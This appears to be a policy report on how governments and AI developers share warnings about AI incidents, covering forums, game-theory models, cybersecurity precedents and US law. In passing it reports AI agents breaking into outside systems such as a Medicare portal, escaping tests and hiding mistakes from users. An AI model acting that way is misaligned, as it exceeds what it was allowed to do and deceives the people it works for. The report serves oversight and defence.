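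Wide membership tends to produce vague texts. In February 2025, 61 countries and blocs signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. China and India signed, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*, but the United States and Britain refused. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* quotes a British spokesperson as saying that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address harder questions of national security.

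Small groups can keep secrets more easily and agree sooner. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has argued for cooperation among the leading AI powers, meaning the United States, China, France and Canada, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. The United States and China matter most because they have most of the frontier developers, but they also trust each other least. Balakrishnan named this lack of trust as the main obstacle to his own, much wider proposal.

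Events in 2026 give only limited support to the idea that smaller groups do better. The Paris Call had at most nine governments on its first lists, yet its signatories could not agree on a deadline or a recipient for incident reports. The G7 is smaller still, and one of its members cut off the others' citizens from new models. A group's size seems to matter less than whether it includes the governments that oversee the developers and whether those governments are willing to share.

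Speed also depends on what the members have to do. A large body needs months to agree on a rule, but one member can warn another without waiting for the rest. Wide membership therefore does little to delay a short first notice, while a small group is better suited to sharing the details of an unrepaired flaw. Britain may be able to take a middle course between wide and small groups when it chairs the G20 in 2027, since the G20 includes both the United States and China, and the British government has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda.

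The table shows which forums an official could use for an urgent warning in early December 2026.

| Forum | Members | Information it receives | Urgent warning? | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN cyber contact directory | More than 100 states | Messages between national contacts | Yes, but nobody has to answer | A tested list of contacts |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Briefings and complaints from states | Only for the gravest cases, and without technical staff | A meeting on AI in September 2026 |
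| Paris Call | Six to nine governments on the first lists, plus companies | None yet | Not yet; signatories may explore a mechanism | A declaration |
| UN scientific panel | 40 individual experts | Research and published accounts of incidents | No | Assessments of the evidence |
| Global Dialogue and General Assembly | All UN member states | Statements and proposals | No | Political discussion |
| ITU | UN member states, with companies and researchers | Technical proposals | No | Work on standards for AI agents |
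| Hiroshima process and OECD | G7, with reports from companies | Companies' descriptions of their procedures | No | A code of conduct and public reports |
| Network of AI security institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Testing methods and results | No formal duty or channel | Joint testing exercises |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China | None specified | No, as proposed | A proposal |

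## Why companies and states hold information back

Even a forum built to carry urgent warnings, such as the UN's directory of cyber contacts, can only pass on what somebody decides to send. The organisation that knows most about an incident often has the least to gain from telling others, because it pays for the staff time and takes the blame, while the recipients avoid the next attack. Economists studied this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging industries to set up ISACs, and researchers have since measured the results of some cybersecurity schemes.

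### Two models of sharing between firms

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each decide how much to spend on protecting their data. Spending makes a breach less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If one firm shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other firm. The first firm tries to keep this total as low as possible:

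expected cost = P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' spending, θ₂ is the share of its knowledge that the second firm passes on (from 0 to 1), P is the probability that the first firm suffers a breach, and L₁ is what a breach would cost it.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, the firms spend 10 and 8 on security when neither shares information. If the first is forced to share a quarter of its knowledge and the second is forced to share half, they spend about 6.9 and 6.3 and are exactly as secure as before. (The paper prints 6.99 for the first figure, but its own formula gives 6.86.) Their combined cost, including expected losses from breaches, falls from 29 to about 24. It would fall slightly further, to 23.7, if the second firm spent about a third more, but that firm has no reason to pay for the other's protection.

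If each firm can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything, even though passing on information costs nothing in this model. A firm that receives help cuts its own security budget and then has less to offer in return. Each firm can lower its own costs by sharing less, as long as the other shares anything. Their combined cost therefore returns to 29.

If customers leave a hacked company for its competitor, the competitor gains by keeping a warning to itself. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out this more obvious motive by assuming that a breach at one firm doesn't affect the other's profits. Their paper cites a 2002 survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it told an ISAC.

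The proposed remedy is to charge each member for the losses that other members suffer, and pay it a fixed sum equal to the losses those members would expect if everyone shared fully. A firm would then lose money whenever its silence let another member get hacked. The organiser would have to know every member's losses and how they depend on everyone's spending. That would be hard even for an ISAC, and for AI it seems impossible, because nobody can say how much a jailbreak cost the industry or how much an earlier warning would have saved.

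Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Two competitors first choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then set their prices. A firm that shares faces a "leakage cost", because news of its breach may get out and drive customers away. But customers also feel safer when they know firms are cooperating, so demand can rise for both. Under these assumptions, the firms share some of what they know, but always less than would be best for society.

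Close competitors share more than distant ones, because firms with nearly identical products suffer most from price wars, and better security lets both charge more. Large firms also share more, because customers' extra confidence brings them more sales. If one firm commits to sharing first, both share more than if they decide at the same time. This is encouraging for any AI developer willing to go first, although customers pay for part of the benefit through higher prices.

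This result holds only if cooperation makes customers more confident. If it puts them off, the firms go back to sharing nothing. Either could happen with AI. A hospital might prefer to buy from an industry that pools its warnings, or it might read about dozens of agents breaking into websites and postpone the purchase. Neither paper tests its model against data, so both are more useful for identifying what might matter than for predicting how much AI companies will share.

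### A repeated game

In both models, the firms decide only once how much to share and can't punish each other later. Real companies deal with each other for years. The following game uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference this makes.

In each round, each of n members can share a finding. A member that shares loses c and gives each of the others a benefit of b. If the others catch a member withholding, they exclude it for good. The weight d, between 0 and 1, measures how much members care about the next round. If d is 0.4, a gain in the next round counts for 40 per cent as much as the same gain now.

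When everyone shares, each member gains (n−1)b − c per round. A member that withholds gains the full (n−1)b once, and then nothing. It saves c today but gives up all its later gains, which are worth d/(1−d) times one round's gain. Sharing therefore lasts if

c ≤ d/(1−d) × ((n−1)b − c), which simplifies to d ≥ c/((n−1)b)

The table uses b = 2 and c = 4. Six members is also the current size of the Frontier Model Forum.

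| Case | Gain per round when all share | Lowest d at which sharing lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Six members, withholding always detected | 6 | 0.40 |
| Two members, withholding always detected | −2 | 2.00, which is impossible |
| Six members who count 30% of recipients' gains as their own loss | 3 | 0.70 |
| Six members, withholding detected a quarter of the time | 6 | 0.73 |
| Six members, with both problems | 3 | 0.90 |

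In the first case, a member can take 10 once or 6 in every round, so it needs only moderate patience to keep sharing. With two members, each gives up 4 and receives 2, so cooperating leaves both worse off no matter how much they value future rounds.

For any pair, the threshold is c/b, where c is the sender's loss from sharing a warning and b is the recipient's gain. A channel between two governments, such as the one Washington and Beijing are planning, can therefore last only if the gain exceeds the loss. This favours short notices about dangerous accidents, which do the sender little harm and could prevent a crisis, over detailed reports on unreleased models.

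The third case adds competition. A member's finding brings the others a total benefit of 10. If the member counts 30 per cent of that as its own loss, its cost rises from 4 to 7. The threshold becomes c/((n−1)b) + 0.3, so it stays above 0.3 however many competitors join.

The fourth case combines competition with poor detection, so a member that withholds keeps receiving everyone else's findings for four rounds on average before it is caught. If q is the chance of detection in each round, the threshold is c/(c + q((n−1)b − c)), or 4/5.5 with these numbers, which means members must care about the next round at least 73% as much as about the present one. This is probably the most realistic case for AI, because a developer's own records are often the only proof that it knew about something.

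The threat of exclusion may not be credible, because the remaining members would lose the excluded member's findings. If the Forum expelled OpenAI, the other five companies would hear less about OpenAI's incidents, so they might well forgive it instead. The game also treats all findings as equally valuable, whereas a real company could regularly share minor jailbreaks, withhold its worst incident and still appear to cooperate fully.

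Even a high enough d does not guarantee sharing. If everyone else is silent, a member that shares loses 4 and gains nothing, so silence is also stable. The value of d depends on the chance that there will be a next round as well as on patience. That chance looks small to a company that expects a competitor to overtake it within a year, or to a government that expects relations with the other side to collapse.

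### What sharing costs the sender

The cost c includes the hours that engineers spend writing a warning, but for AI incidents that is likely to be the smallest part. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. Damage to a company's reputation can do as much harm. Gal-Or and Ghose cite the online retailer Egghead.com, which suffered a customer backlash after it was hacked in 2000 and later went bankrupt, partly as a result. They also cite a 2002 report in which IT executives worried more about losing customers' trust than about direct financial losses from a breach.

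AI developers have a further reason to worry, since their own models caused many of the 2026 incidents. A company that searches its records carefully may look worse than one that doesn't. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by going back through old test runs, and a competitor that hadn't looked would have had nothing to announce. Fear of bad publicity can therefore discourage companies from searching as well as from sharing. Governments can reduce this fear by keeping a first notice confidential for a while, but they also have failures they would rather not disclose, such as a public website that carried out a stranger's commands without asking for a password.

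A useful incident report may also reveal commercial secrets, such as the existence of an unreleased model, the tasks the company trains it on, the tools it can use and what the company's monitoring missed. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an American centre where AI companies and intelligence agencies would exchange classified information about threats. Companies would send material such as suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and findings about what models can do, but would withhold proprietary information and logs that identify users.

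That rule is sensible in most cases but fails in the most important ones, because the abilities of an unreleased model are both a security matter and a trade secret. Her suggestion that the centre combine anonymised data, so that companies don't pass it directly to each other, would help more. But there are so few frontier developers that an engineer could often guess whose model a report described.

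A company's commercial motive to withhold a warning depends on who would benefit from it. If a developer finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model, telling the competitor spares it embarrassment. But when developers keep quiet about distillation attacks, the company that gains is outside their group, which may be why fierce competitors have been willing to share information about these attacks.

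Governments worry most about exposing their sources. An agency that reads a terrorist group's messages may know that the group is asking chatbots about pathogens, and the chatbots' developers need that knowledge to build realistic safeguards. But removing whatever would expose the source may also remove the detail the developers need, as with the Five Eyes agencies' public warnings.

Hersman also sees a practical obstacle in security clearances, because clearing company staff to read secret material is slow and, in the United States, only citizens qualify. She thinks circulating such material widely inside AI companies, especially those with foreign staff, is neither realistic nor appropriate, and suggests clearing a small group of experts and giving others one-off briefings. The engineer who builds the filter might then have to follow a colleague's instructions without knowing the reason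 for them.

A state may also want to keep a flaw secret for its own use. The NSA reportedly did this for years with a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Someone stole the attack code and published it, and in May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread through British hospitals. An agency that finds a way to make a foreign AI model reveal its users' data has the same reason to keep the method secret. Secrecy may be riskier with AI, because models from different countries can share a weakness that may also expose the agency's own citizens.

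Hersman believes trust between AI companies and the US government is low after Washington's intervention in June led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Another developer that discovers a jailbreak must now consider that reporting it could take its best product off the market. Hersman therefore wants clear barriers to stop officials from using shared data to punish companies. Such barriers would encourage reporting, but regulators could hardly ignore a serious danger just because they learned of it from shared data.

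### Warnings that teach attackers

Some secrecy protects the public. A good description of a flaw can help attackers exploit it as well as help defenders fix it, and each additional recipient, even a trusted reporting centre, is another place from which it can leak. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two cases from 2003 involving CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government. In one, the security company NGSS cut its ties with CERT, claiming that CERT had passed details of flaws to outsiders, including potential competitors. In the other, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a fatal flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

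A description of an ordinary software flaw becomes much less dangerous once most users have installed the update that fixes it, which is the reasoning behind disclosure deadlines such as Project Glasswing's. A jailbreak that has no complete fix may never be safe to describe publicly.

Information about biological threats is even harder to share. According to Hersman, cyber attacks are common and fairly predictable, and defenders already have ways to discuss them, at least when no secrets are involved. Real cases of biological misuse are rare, and companies and governments have no established way to exchange information about them. Any report that explains exactly how a model helped design a pathogen would itself be dangerous. Sending such findings also carries legal risk, which is another reason to withhold them.

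A developer worried that an attack method will leak can still help its peers without disclosing it. It could give them a filter that recognises the dangerous prompts, or test their models itself and tell them only whether the attack worked. Attackers who obtained the filter could probe it for gaps, but that is harder than copying a finished prompt.

In the game, a risk of leaks that grows with every recipient acts like the loss to competitors. It keeps the threshold above a minimum, however many new members join. This is a reason to keep a group small if its members exchange working attacks, but not if they only pass on short notices of break-ins.

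### What happened in cybersecurity

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the US government has run since 2016, is one of the largest sharing schemes. CISA uses this free service to pass threat indicators automatically between federal agencies, companies and foreign partners. A 2024 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the number of indicators shared fell by 93 per cent, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

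Most of the lost indicators had come from one federal agency, which stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about moving its data into AIS. The auditors also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit contributors. CISA had paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation didn't know the service existed.

The inspector general's follow-up, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives figures for later years too.

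| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation had already halved by 2021, so the pause in outreach can't explain most of the decline. The volume of information shared hardly depended on the number of participants. It recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants.

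CISA officials told the inspector general that some federal agencies preferred to share only with other agencies. Some didn't want to spend staff time preparing their data for outsiders, and others thought they had nothing new to offer. Recipients complained more about the difficulty of finding the indicators relevant to their industry than about the number of indicators.

These explanations fit the idea that the burden of sharing falls on the sender, but they are weak evidence of deliberate free riding. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views and only ten replied, all of them private organisations. Those the auditors interviewed found AIS useful. The figures also don't measure how many indicators the participants held back.

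AI information sharing probably has the same dependence on one contributor. The Forum has six companies, so the loss of one could remove most of what the others hear about a particular kind of incident, and outsiders wouldn't notice because the Forum publishes no counts. Volume is a poor measure of sharing about AI. Software can produce millions of indicators, but one clear account of how an agent escaped from a test could be more useful to another developer than all of them.

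Organisations may have much to learn from each other. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, compared the indicators sold by two leading commercial providers with each other and with four large free feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both providers claimed to track, the average overlap was 2.5 to 4.0 per cent. The few indicators that appeared in both providers' feeds reached the second about a month after the first, on average.

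LARGnet's *The added value of threat intelligence* quotes the study's finding that 13.0 per cent of the first provider's indicators appeared in the second's collection, but only 1.3 per cent of the second's appeared in the first's. The second collection must therefore have been about ten times as large.

The difference between providers suggests that each sees a different part of the threat, so pooling would help everyone and b in the game would be high. But some of the difference may be error. *Reading the Tea leaves*, a separate 2019 comparison of public and commercial feeds, found significant limitations in their coverage and accuracy. The providers also had a reason not to pool their information, because they were selling it.

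The researchers interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds and found that they judged the feeds mostly by informal rules of thumb. Bouwman told Dark Reading that buyers in this market, unlike sellers, don't know what is being sold. Members of an AI sharing group are in a similar position to these buyers. If they can't tell what is missing from a partner's contribution, they will rarely catch the partner withholding information, which is the problem in the fourth case of the game.

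The low overlap may not hold for AI threat information. An AI developer sees misuse only on its own platform, so the account names and network addresses it records could differ from a competitor's even when the attacker is the same. Jailbreaks may overlap much more, because the same prompt can work on several models and spread quickly among users. Comparing two developers' collections would settle this, but no such comparison seems to be public.

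During the COVID-19 pandemic, volunteers formed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which attracted over 4,000 members and made its threat data freely available. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) tracked the coalition, which they called the largest such volunteer community known to date, to learn whether collaboration on this scale improved coverage of threats and whether free data helped defenders act. They found that the coalition mostly aggregated information that industry sources already had.

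In the game, every new member brings a new finding, but most of the coalition's members evidently brought none. The problem is likely to be worse for AI. Admitting another 50 countries to a sharing scheme would get warnings to many more defenders, which is a good reason to do it, but would add little new information unless some of those countries hosted frontier developers.

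## Legal and secrecy rules that restrict sharing

The law may forbid a company or government from sharing AI threat information, but more often it is unclear whether the law allows it. Most of the evidence about the 2026 incidents is in the United States. The American law that gives companies the most reassurance about sharing such evidence is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

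Before 2015, an American company that told others about a flaw in its systems risked an antitrust inquiry, a shareholder lawsuit or the exposure of secrets to competitors, according to *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. CNAS gives the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000 as an example of the harm done when information isn't shared. A sharing body for financial firms learned of the virus hours before the government did but didn't alert the relevant agencies directly, and the virus reached an estimated 10 per cent of internet-connected devices. The case is better evidence of that harm than of why organisations don't share, because CNAS doesn't show that fear of lawsuits kept the body quiet.

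Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. People usually call it CISA 2015, which invites confusion with the agency CISA, so "the 2015 Act" is clearer. It permits companies to share two things, "cyber threat indicators" (information needed to describe or identify a threat) and defensive measures, and it never requires them to. A company that follows the Act's conditions gets several protections:

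- Courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit over the sharing itself. If the recipient is the federal government, this generally holds only when the company uses the channels that the Department of Homeland Security has set up.
- Competitors can exchange indicators, and help each other investigate a threat, without breaking antitrust law.
- Nobody can obtain the shared material through freedom of information requests.
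- Governments may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, although it may inform new cybersecurity rules.
- The company keeps its trade secrets and legal privilege, as Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains.

In return, the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* requires the company to remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

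Another provision of the 2015 Act makes free riding easier. Federal agencies can't make a company's access to threat indicators depend on what it contributes, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*. This protects companies from pressure to share, but it also lets them receive government warnings for years without providing any of their own.

Congress passed the Act for ten years and let it expire on 30 September 2025. Its protections lapsed for six weeks, until a spending law of 12 November restored them to 30 January 2026. They then lapsed again for a few days. On 3 February, President Trump signed an extension to 30 September. It applied retroactively, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), and changed only the end date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September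 2026* (2026). Another stopgap moved the end date to 11 December. Trump signed it on 2 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* (2026).

The effect of the lapses is uncertain. A congressional staffer quoted by CNAS predicted that expiry would cut the flow of threat information by "maybe" 80 to 90 per cent. But the autumn lapse appears to have had a limited effect on actual sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Neither source gives measurements. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law. If so, the short lapse is a poor guide to the effect of a permanent one. The renewal was retroactive, so it covered companies that had taken the risk of sharing during the lapse, but a lawyer advising a company in October 2025 couldn't have counted on that.

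More depends on the Act now than in 2025. In July, industry associations wrote to House leaders that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, relies on the Act's protections. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes the letter and reports that the main obstacle to a longer renewal is Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the responsible Senate committee, who wants the law to address his concerns about free speech.

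Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would renew the Act to 2035, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep it. The Senate had not begun debating its own version because a July vote to start debate failed 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported that the defence bill and the next stopgap were both still pending on 3 December. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another stopgap looked inevitable, and the White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March. That stopgap will probably extend the Act by a few more months. The Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, so Paul will presumably lose his chairmanship but keep his vote.

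### Jailbreaks and agents under the Act

Whether the Act protects a warning about AI depends on definitions that Congress wrote for ordinary hacking. An indicator can describe a flaw, the harm from an incident or a way to defeat a "security control". Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. The table applies these definitions to AI cases. No court is known to have tested any of them.

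| What the company wants to share | Protected? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How someone stole a model's weights | Yes | The thief broke the confidentiality of information on a system |
| A trick that hijacks an agent and takes over the user's computer | Yes | It defeats controls that protect the user's system |
| A jailbreak that makes a model write attack code | Probably | The safeguard protects information systems, though mostly other people's |
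| A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen | Doubtful | The safeguard protects people from disease |
| Signs of a distillation attack | Uncertain | The Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service |
| How OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal | Yes, for the method and the hole | The agent made an unauthorised effort to get at protected files |
| A model that hides its mistakes from a user | Probably not | Nobody's system or data is under attack |

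A lawyer could argue that any jailbreak damages the integrity of the model, which is software on an information system, and that the Act therefore covers the pathogen case. This argument is reasonable, but a company deciding whether to send a dangerous finding to five competitors would want more legal certainty.

Agents acting without instructions fit the Act better than they fit STIX. The Act defines a "cybersecurity threat" as an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm a system's security, and it doesn't require a malicious person behind the action. OpenAI could therefore share the commands its agent sent without accusing anybody of a crime. Other developers would learn the most from its account of what the agent had been asked to do, or of how training might have encouraged the behaviour, but that account is less clearly protected. The Act covers other attributes of a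 threat only as far as the information is necessary to describe or identify it.

Whether distillation qualifies depends largely on the word "solely". Anthropic accused the Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, which goes beyond violating terms of service, and a reseller's contract may not be a consumer agreement at all. But the copying must also threaten the security or confidentiality of a system, and most of the answers collected are ones the model gives to any customer. CNAS wants Congress to explicitly protect information about unusual query patterns and coordinated extraction.

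The Department of Homeland Security last updated its guidance on the Act in November 2025 and didn't mention AI, according to CNAS. Section 1706 would add a definition of AI to the statute and update the guidance. Defining AI won't by itself establish whether a jailbreak is an indicator. A page of worked examples would help more, and the department could publish it without waiting for Congress.

### Recipients in other countries

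The Act lets a company share indicators with the federal government and with any "non-federal entity". That term includes private companies but not foreign powers, such as foreign governments and their agencies. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was legal because the Act does not restrict other lawful disclosures, but the Act probably did not protect it. The owners of the German wiki seem to qualify as recipients if they are private. Even then, the Act's protection applies only in American courts, and a German court would apply its own law.

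A company that wants protection can send the warning to Homeland Security and rely on American officials to pass it abroad. After the Chinese state-sponsored group Salt Typhoon broke into American telecommunications networks, cooperation between companies and the FBI led to information being shared with 80 other countries, according to Wiley Rein. The firm credits the Act with a stronger response, though it is hard to know what companies would have shared without it.

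Sending warnings through Washington adds at least one office to a process in which hours can matter, and it lets American officials decide who is warned. Congress could extend the Act's protections to a notice that a company sends directly to the foreign government whose system its agent has entered. Such a notice would mostly contain times, addresses and commands, so the extension needn't cover secret details about the model.

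### Antitrust law and the ANCHOR-CI council

Antitrust law forbids competing companies from fixing prices, dividing up customers or jointly refusing to deal with someone. The exemption in the 2015 Act doesn't cover these practices, or exchanges of customer lists, prices or plans for future competition.

This helps explain why developers have been cautious about sharing information on distillation. If Google sends Anthropic a pattern of suspicious queries, the exemption probably applies, provided distillation counts as a threat. If the two agree to cut off the same reseller, the reseller could call it a boycott, and a file of suspect accounts resembles a customer list. The safest practice is for each company to receive the evidence and decide alone whom to block. Hersman cites a 2014 joint statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission as a precedent for well-designed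 sharing that stays within antitrust law. An updated statement with AI examples would take little effort. But it would bind only American authorities, and the European Commission enforces its own competition rules against the same companies.

Much of what executives tell officials in a meeting is neither an indicator nor a defensive measure, so the 2015 Act doesn't cover it. They could talk within the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which Homeland Security created in 2006, until the department closed it in March 2025. According to FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), oil and gas leaders then refused to give the government the findings of a cyber working group and cancelled a meeting, because they no longer knew what they could safely share.

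About 15 months later the department set up a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Its founding document omits the old council's liability protections, according to *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, from Health-ISAC, the health industry's sharing centre. Health-ISAC's chief security officer, Errol Weiss, said executives had counted on those protections to discuss vulnerabilities candidly.

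FDD describes the old protections more narrowly, as an exemption from the rules that make advisory committees hold open meetings and publish records, which reduced the antitrust risk. The difference matters because the department can probably keep a council's meetings private on its own authority, while a real shield against lawsuits would need an act of Congress. For AI, the lack of protection matters most to hospitals and power companies, which would use such meetings to tell developers how an AI agent could get into their networks. The White House task force discussed this problem on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, but no new protection has followed.

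### Classified intelligence

Classification rules bind officials and everyone they have cleared, including company staff. The 2015 Act gives no immunity to anyone who mishandles classified information. A cleared Google engineer in California who described a secret warning to an uncleared colleague at Google DeepMind in London could therefore be prosecuted, even if only that colleague could repair the model.

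Originator control, the rule that allies must ask before passing on each other's intelligence, can also delay a warning to a company. If an Australian agency discovered a plan to steal weights from a Californian developer, it could tell the US government at once, but American officials would have to ask Australia before briefing the company. Allies could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance that they can pass on certain details, such as the addresses of hostile servers, without further permission.

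Hersman suggests wider use of "tear lines", which mark off a less secret version of a report for people outside the inner group. She also wants reports declassified on a timetable. Both ideas suit cyber attacks better than biological threats, where the name of a pathogen may itself be the secret.

Several American research groups want to give developers more direct access. Hersman cites the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which proposes a single federal "fusion point" for information on AI risks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which argues for sharing national security intelligence with developers. A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to build partnerships with industry on threat intelligence, joint testing, staff vetting and data-centre security. Hersman considers the memorandum too focused on cyber threats and too reliant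 on improvised arrangements.

Her own plan for a permanent centre is the most detailed. The centre would begin with biological risks, run classified tests of frontier models, borrow staff from companies and agencies, and have company representatives on its governing body. She would keep it separate from foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement, so that an engineer who reports a customer's suspicious prompts isn't working for the police. That separation would be hard to maintain when a prompt suggests that someone is preparing an attack, because officials would have to share some information with the police.

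The plan does less for other countries. Hersman thinks a fully joint centre with Britain would take too long to negotiate. She would rather link the American centre to allied institutes, with the other Five Eyes countries perhaps joining later. She is probably right about the negotiations, but Mistral and most of the British staff at Google DeepMind would depend on whatever text American officials cleared for release.

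### Confidentiality, personal data and export controls

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain, including incident reports from developers. They may still issue warnings, but they may give confidential details to regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. When OpenAI and Anthropic privately told the Commission about their incidents in July, the Commission could have warned another country of the danger, but it would have needed such an arrangement to forward the companies' technical account. The EU could make such sharing easier by negotiating these arrangements before the next incident.

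Personal-data law affects companies as well as governments. A record of how an attacker used a model may include a name, a payment record or a network address, all of which can count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation allows companies to process personal data for network security, within strict limits, but has separate rules for sending it outside the EU. A French developer that wanted to send an attacker's account details to a company in India would have to satisfy both. Contract clauses already approved by the European Commission would cover routine exchanges if the companies signed them in advance.

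A developer reporting a jailbreak can usually delete the user's details and share the prompt, which is the useful part, but in distillation cases the account details are the evidence. The American rule suits distillation cases better because it lets a company keep personal information that relates directly to the threat. China's Data Security Law requires organisations in China to get official approval before they give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency, so a Chinese developer may be unable to answer an urgent request from the FBI.

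Export controls are the most severe of these rules because they carry criminal penalties. They apply to anyone who sends controlled technical data abroad, and under American rules, showing it to a foreign colleague in a California office can also count as an export. A detailed report on how a model helped design a pathogen could contain such data. Hersman argues that developers are therefore safer not sharing, and that legislators may need to change the rules, including by adding "safe harbors" for companies that share in good faith.

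In 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls, exempted technical data about intrusion software that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. Governments could write a similar exemption for AI safety findings. For biological findings, it would have to name the permitted recipients, because a mistake could cause irreversible harm, while an error in a cyber report can at worst expose computers that can be repaired later.

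### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Restrictions on foreign nationals can also disrupt defence at home. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, after a report of a way to bypass those safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it suspended Americans' access too. It restored both models on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

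Biometric Update wrote that the episode raised questions about what evidence supported the restriction and how anyone could have the restriction reviewed. Hersman blames the lack of a standard process, which left both sides making up the rules as they went. Officials may have had good reasons, kept secret, to act quickly, but a foreign government that relied on the models had no way to find out whether they did.

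Nationality was also a poor indicator of risk. On its face, the directive covered a British engineer defending an American hospital but not an American criminal. It also covered the staff of allied AI security institutes, who could have tested the jailbreak independently and told US officials whether it was as serious as they feared.

Foreign organisations that rely on an American model need a second tool. A hospital group in Toronto that uses such a model to find holes in its network, for example, could not have relied on its contract or Canada's membership of Five Eyes to keep it running. The US government could reduce the danger by agreeing exemptions for named allied testers and defenders in advance, and by telling them in confidence the reasons for a suspension. Developers would then have to verify organisations before a crisis, which is easier than checking millions of individual users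 and requires less sensitive personal data.

### Whether voluntary sharing should lead to a duty to report

Companies want assurance that a voluntary warning won't create legal trouble they could have avoided by keeping quiet. This concern underlies both the Frontier Model Forum's case for keeping near-miss reporting voluntary and Hersman's call for barriers against punishment. The objection to such protection is that a company could report its worst incident through a protected channel and then tell regulators that the matter is confidential.

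The 2015 Act limits how far a company can shield information from regulators by sharing it. A company that shares an indicator must still file any report that another law requires it to make to the federal government. Regulators can use the same facts if they obtain them lawfully by another route, and whistleblower protections still apply. The bar on regulatory use covers only a company's lawful activities, so it doesn't excuse a crime.

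The objection is much stronger where no reporting duty exists, as in many of the 2026 incidents. If OpenAI had described the Medicare break-in only to the Forum, none of the other five members would have had to tell Australia, because the Act creates no duty to warn based on a shared indicator. If OpenAI had also sent the indicators to Homeland Security through the protected channel, American regulators would have known about the case but could have done little with that message except draft better rules.

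Lawmakers can avoid most of the conflict by requiring developers to report a serious incident within a set time of discovering it, whether or not they have told their competitors. States have another reason to draft their laws this way, because the 2015 Act overrides state rules that restrict or expressly regulate the sharing it authorises. A Californian law that required a developer to file a report because it had sent a message to the Forum might not survive a legal challenge.

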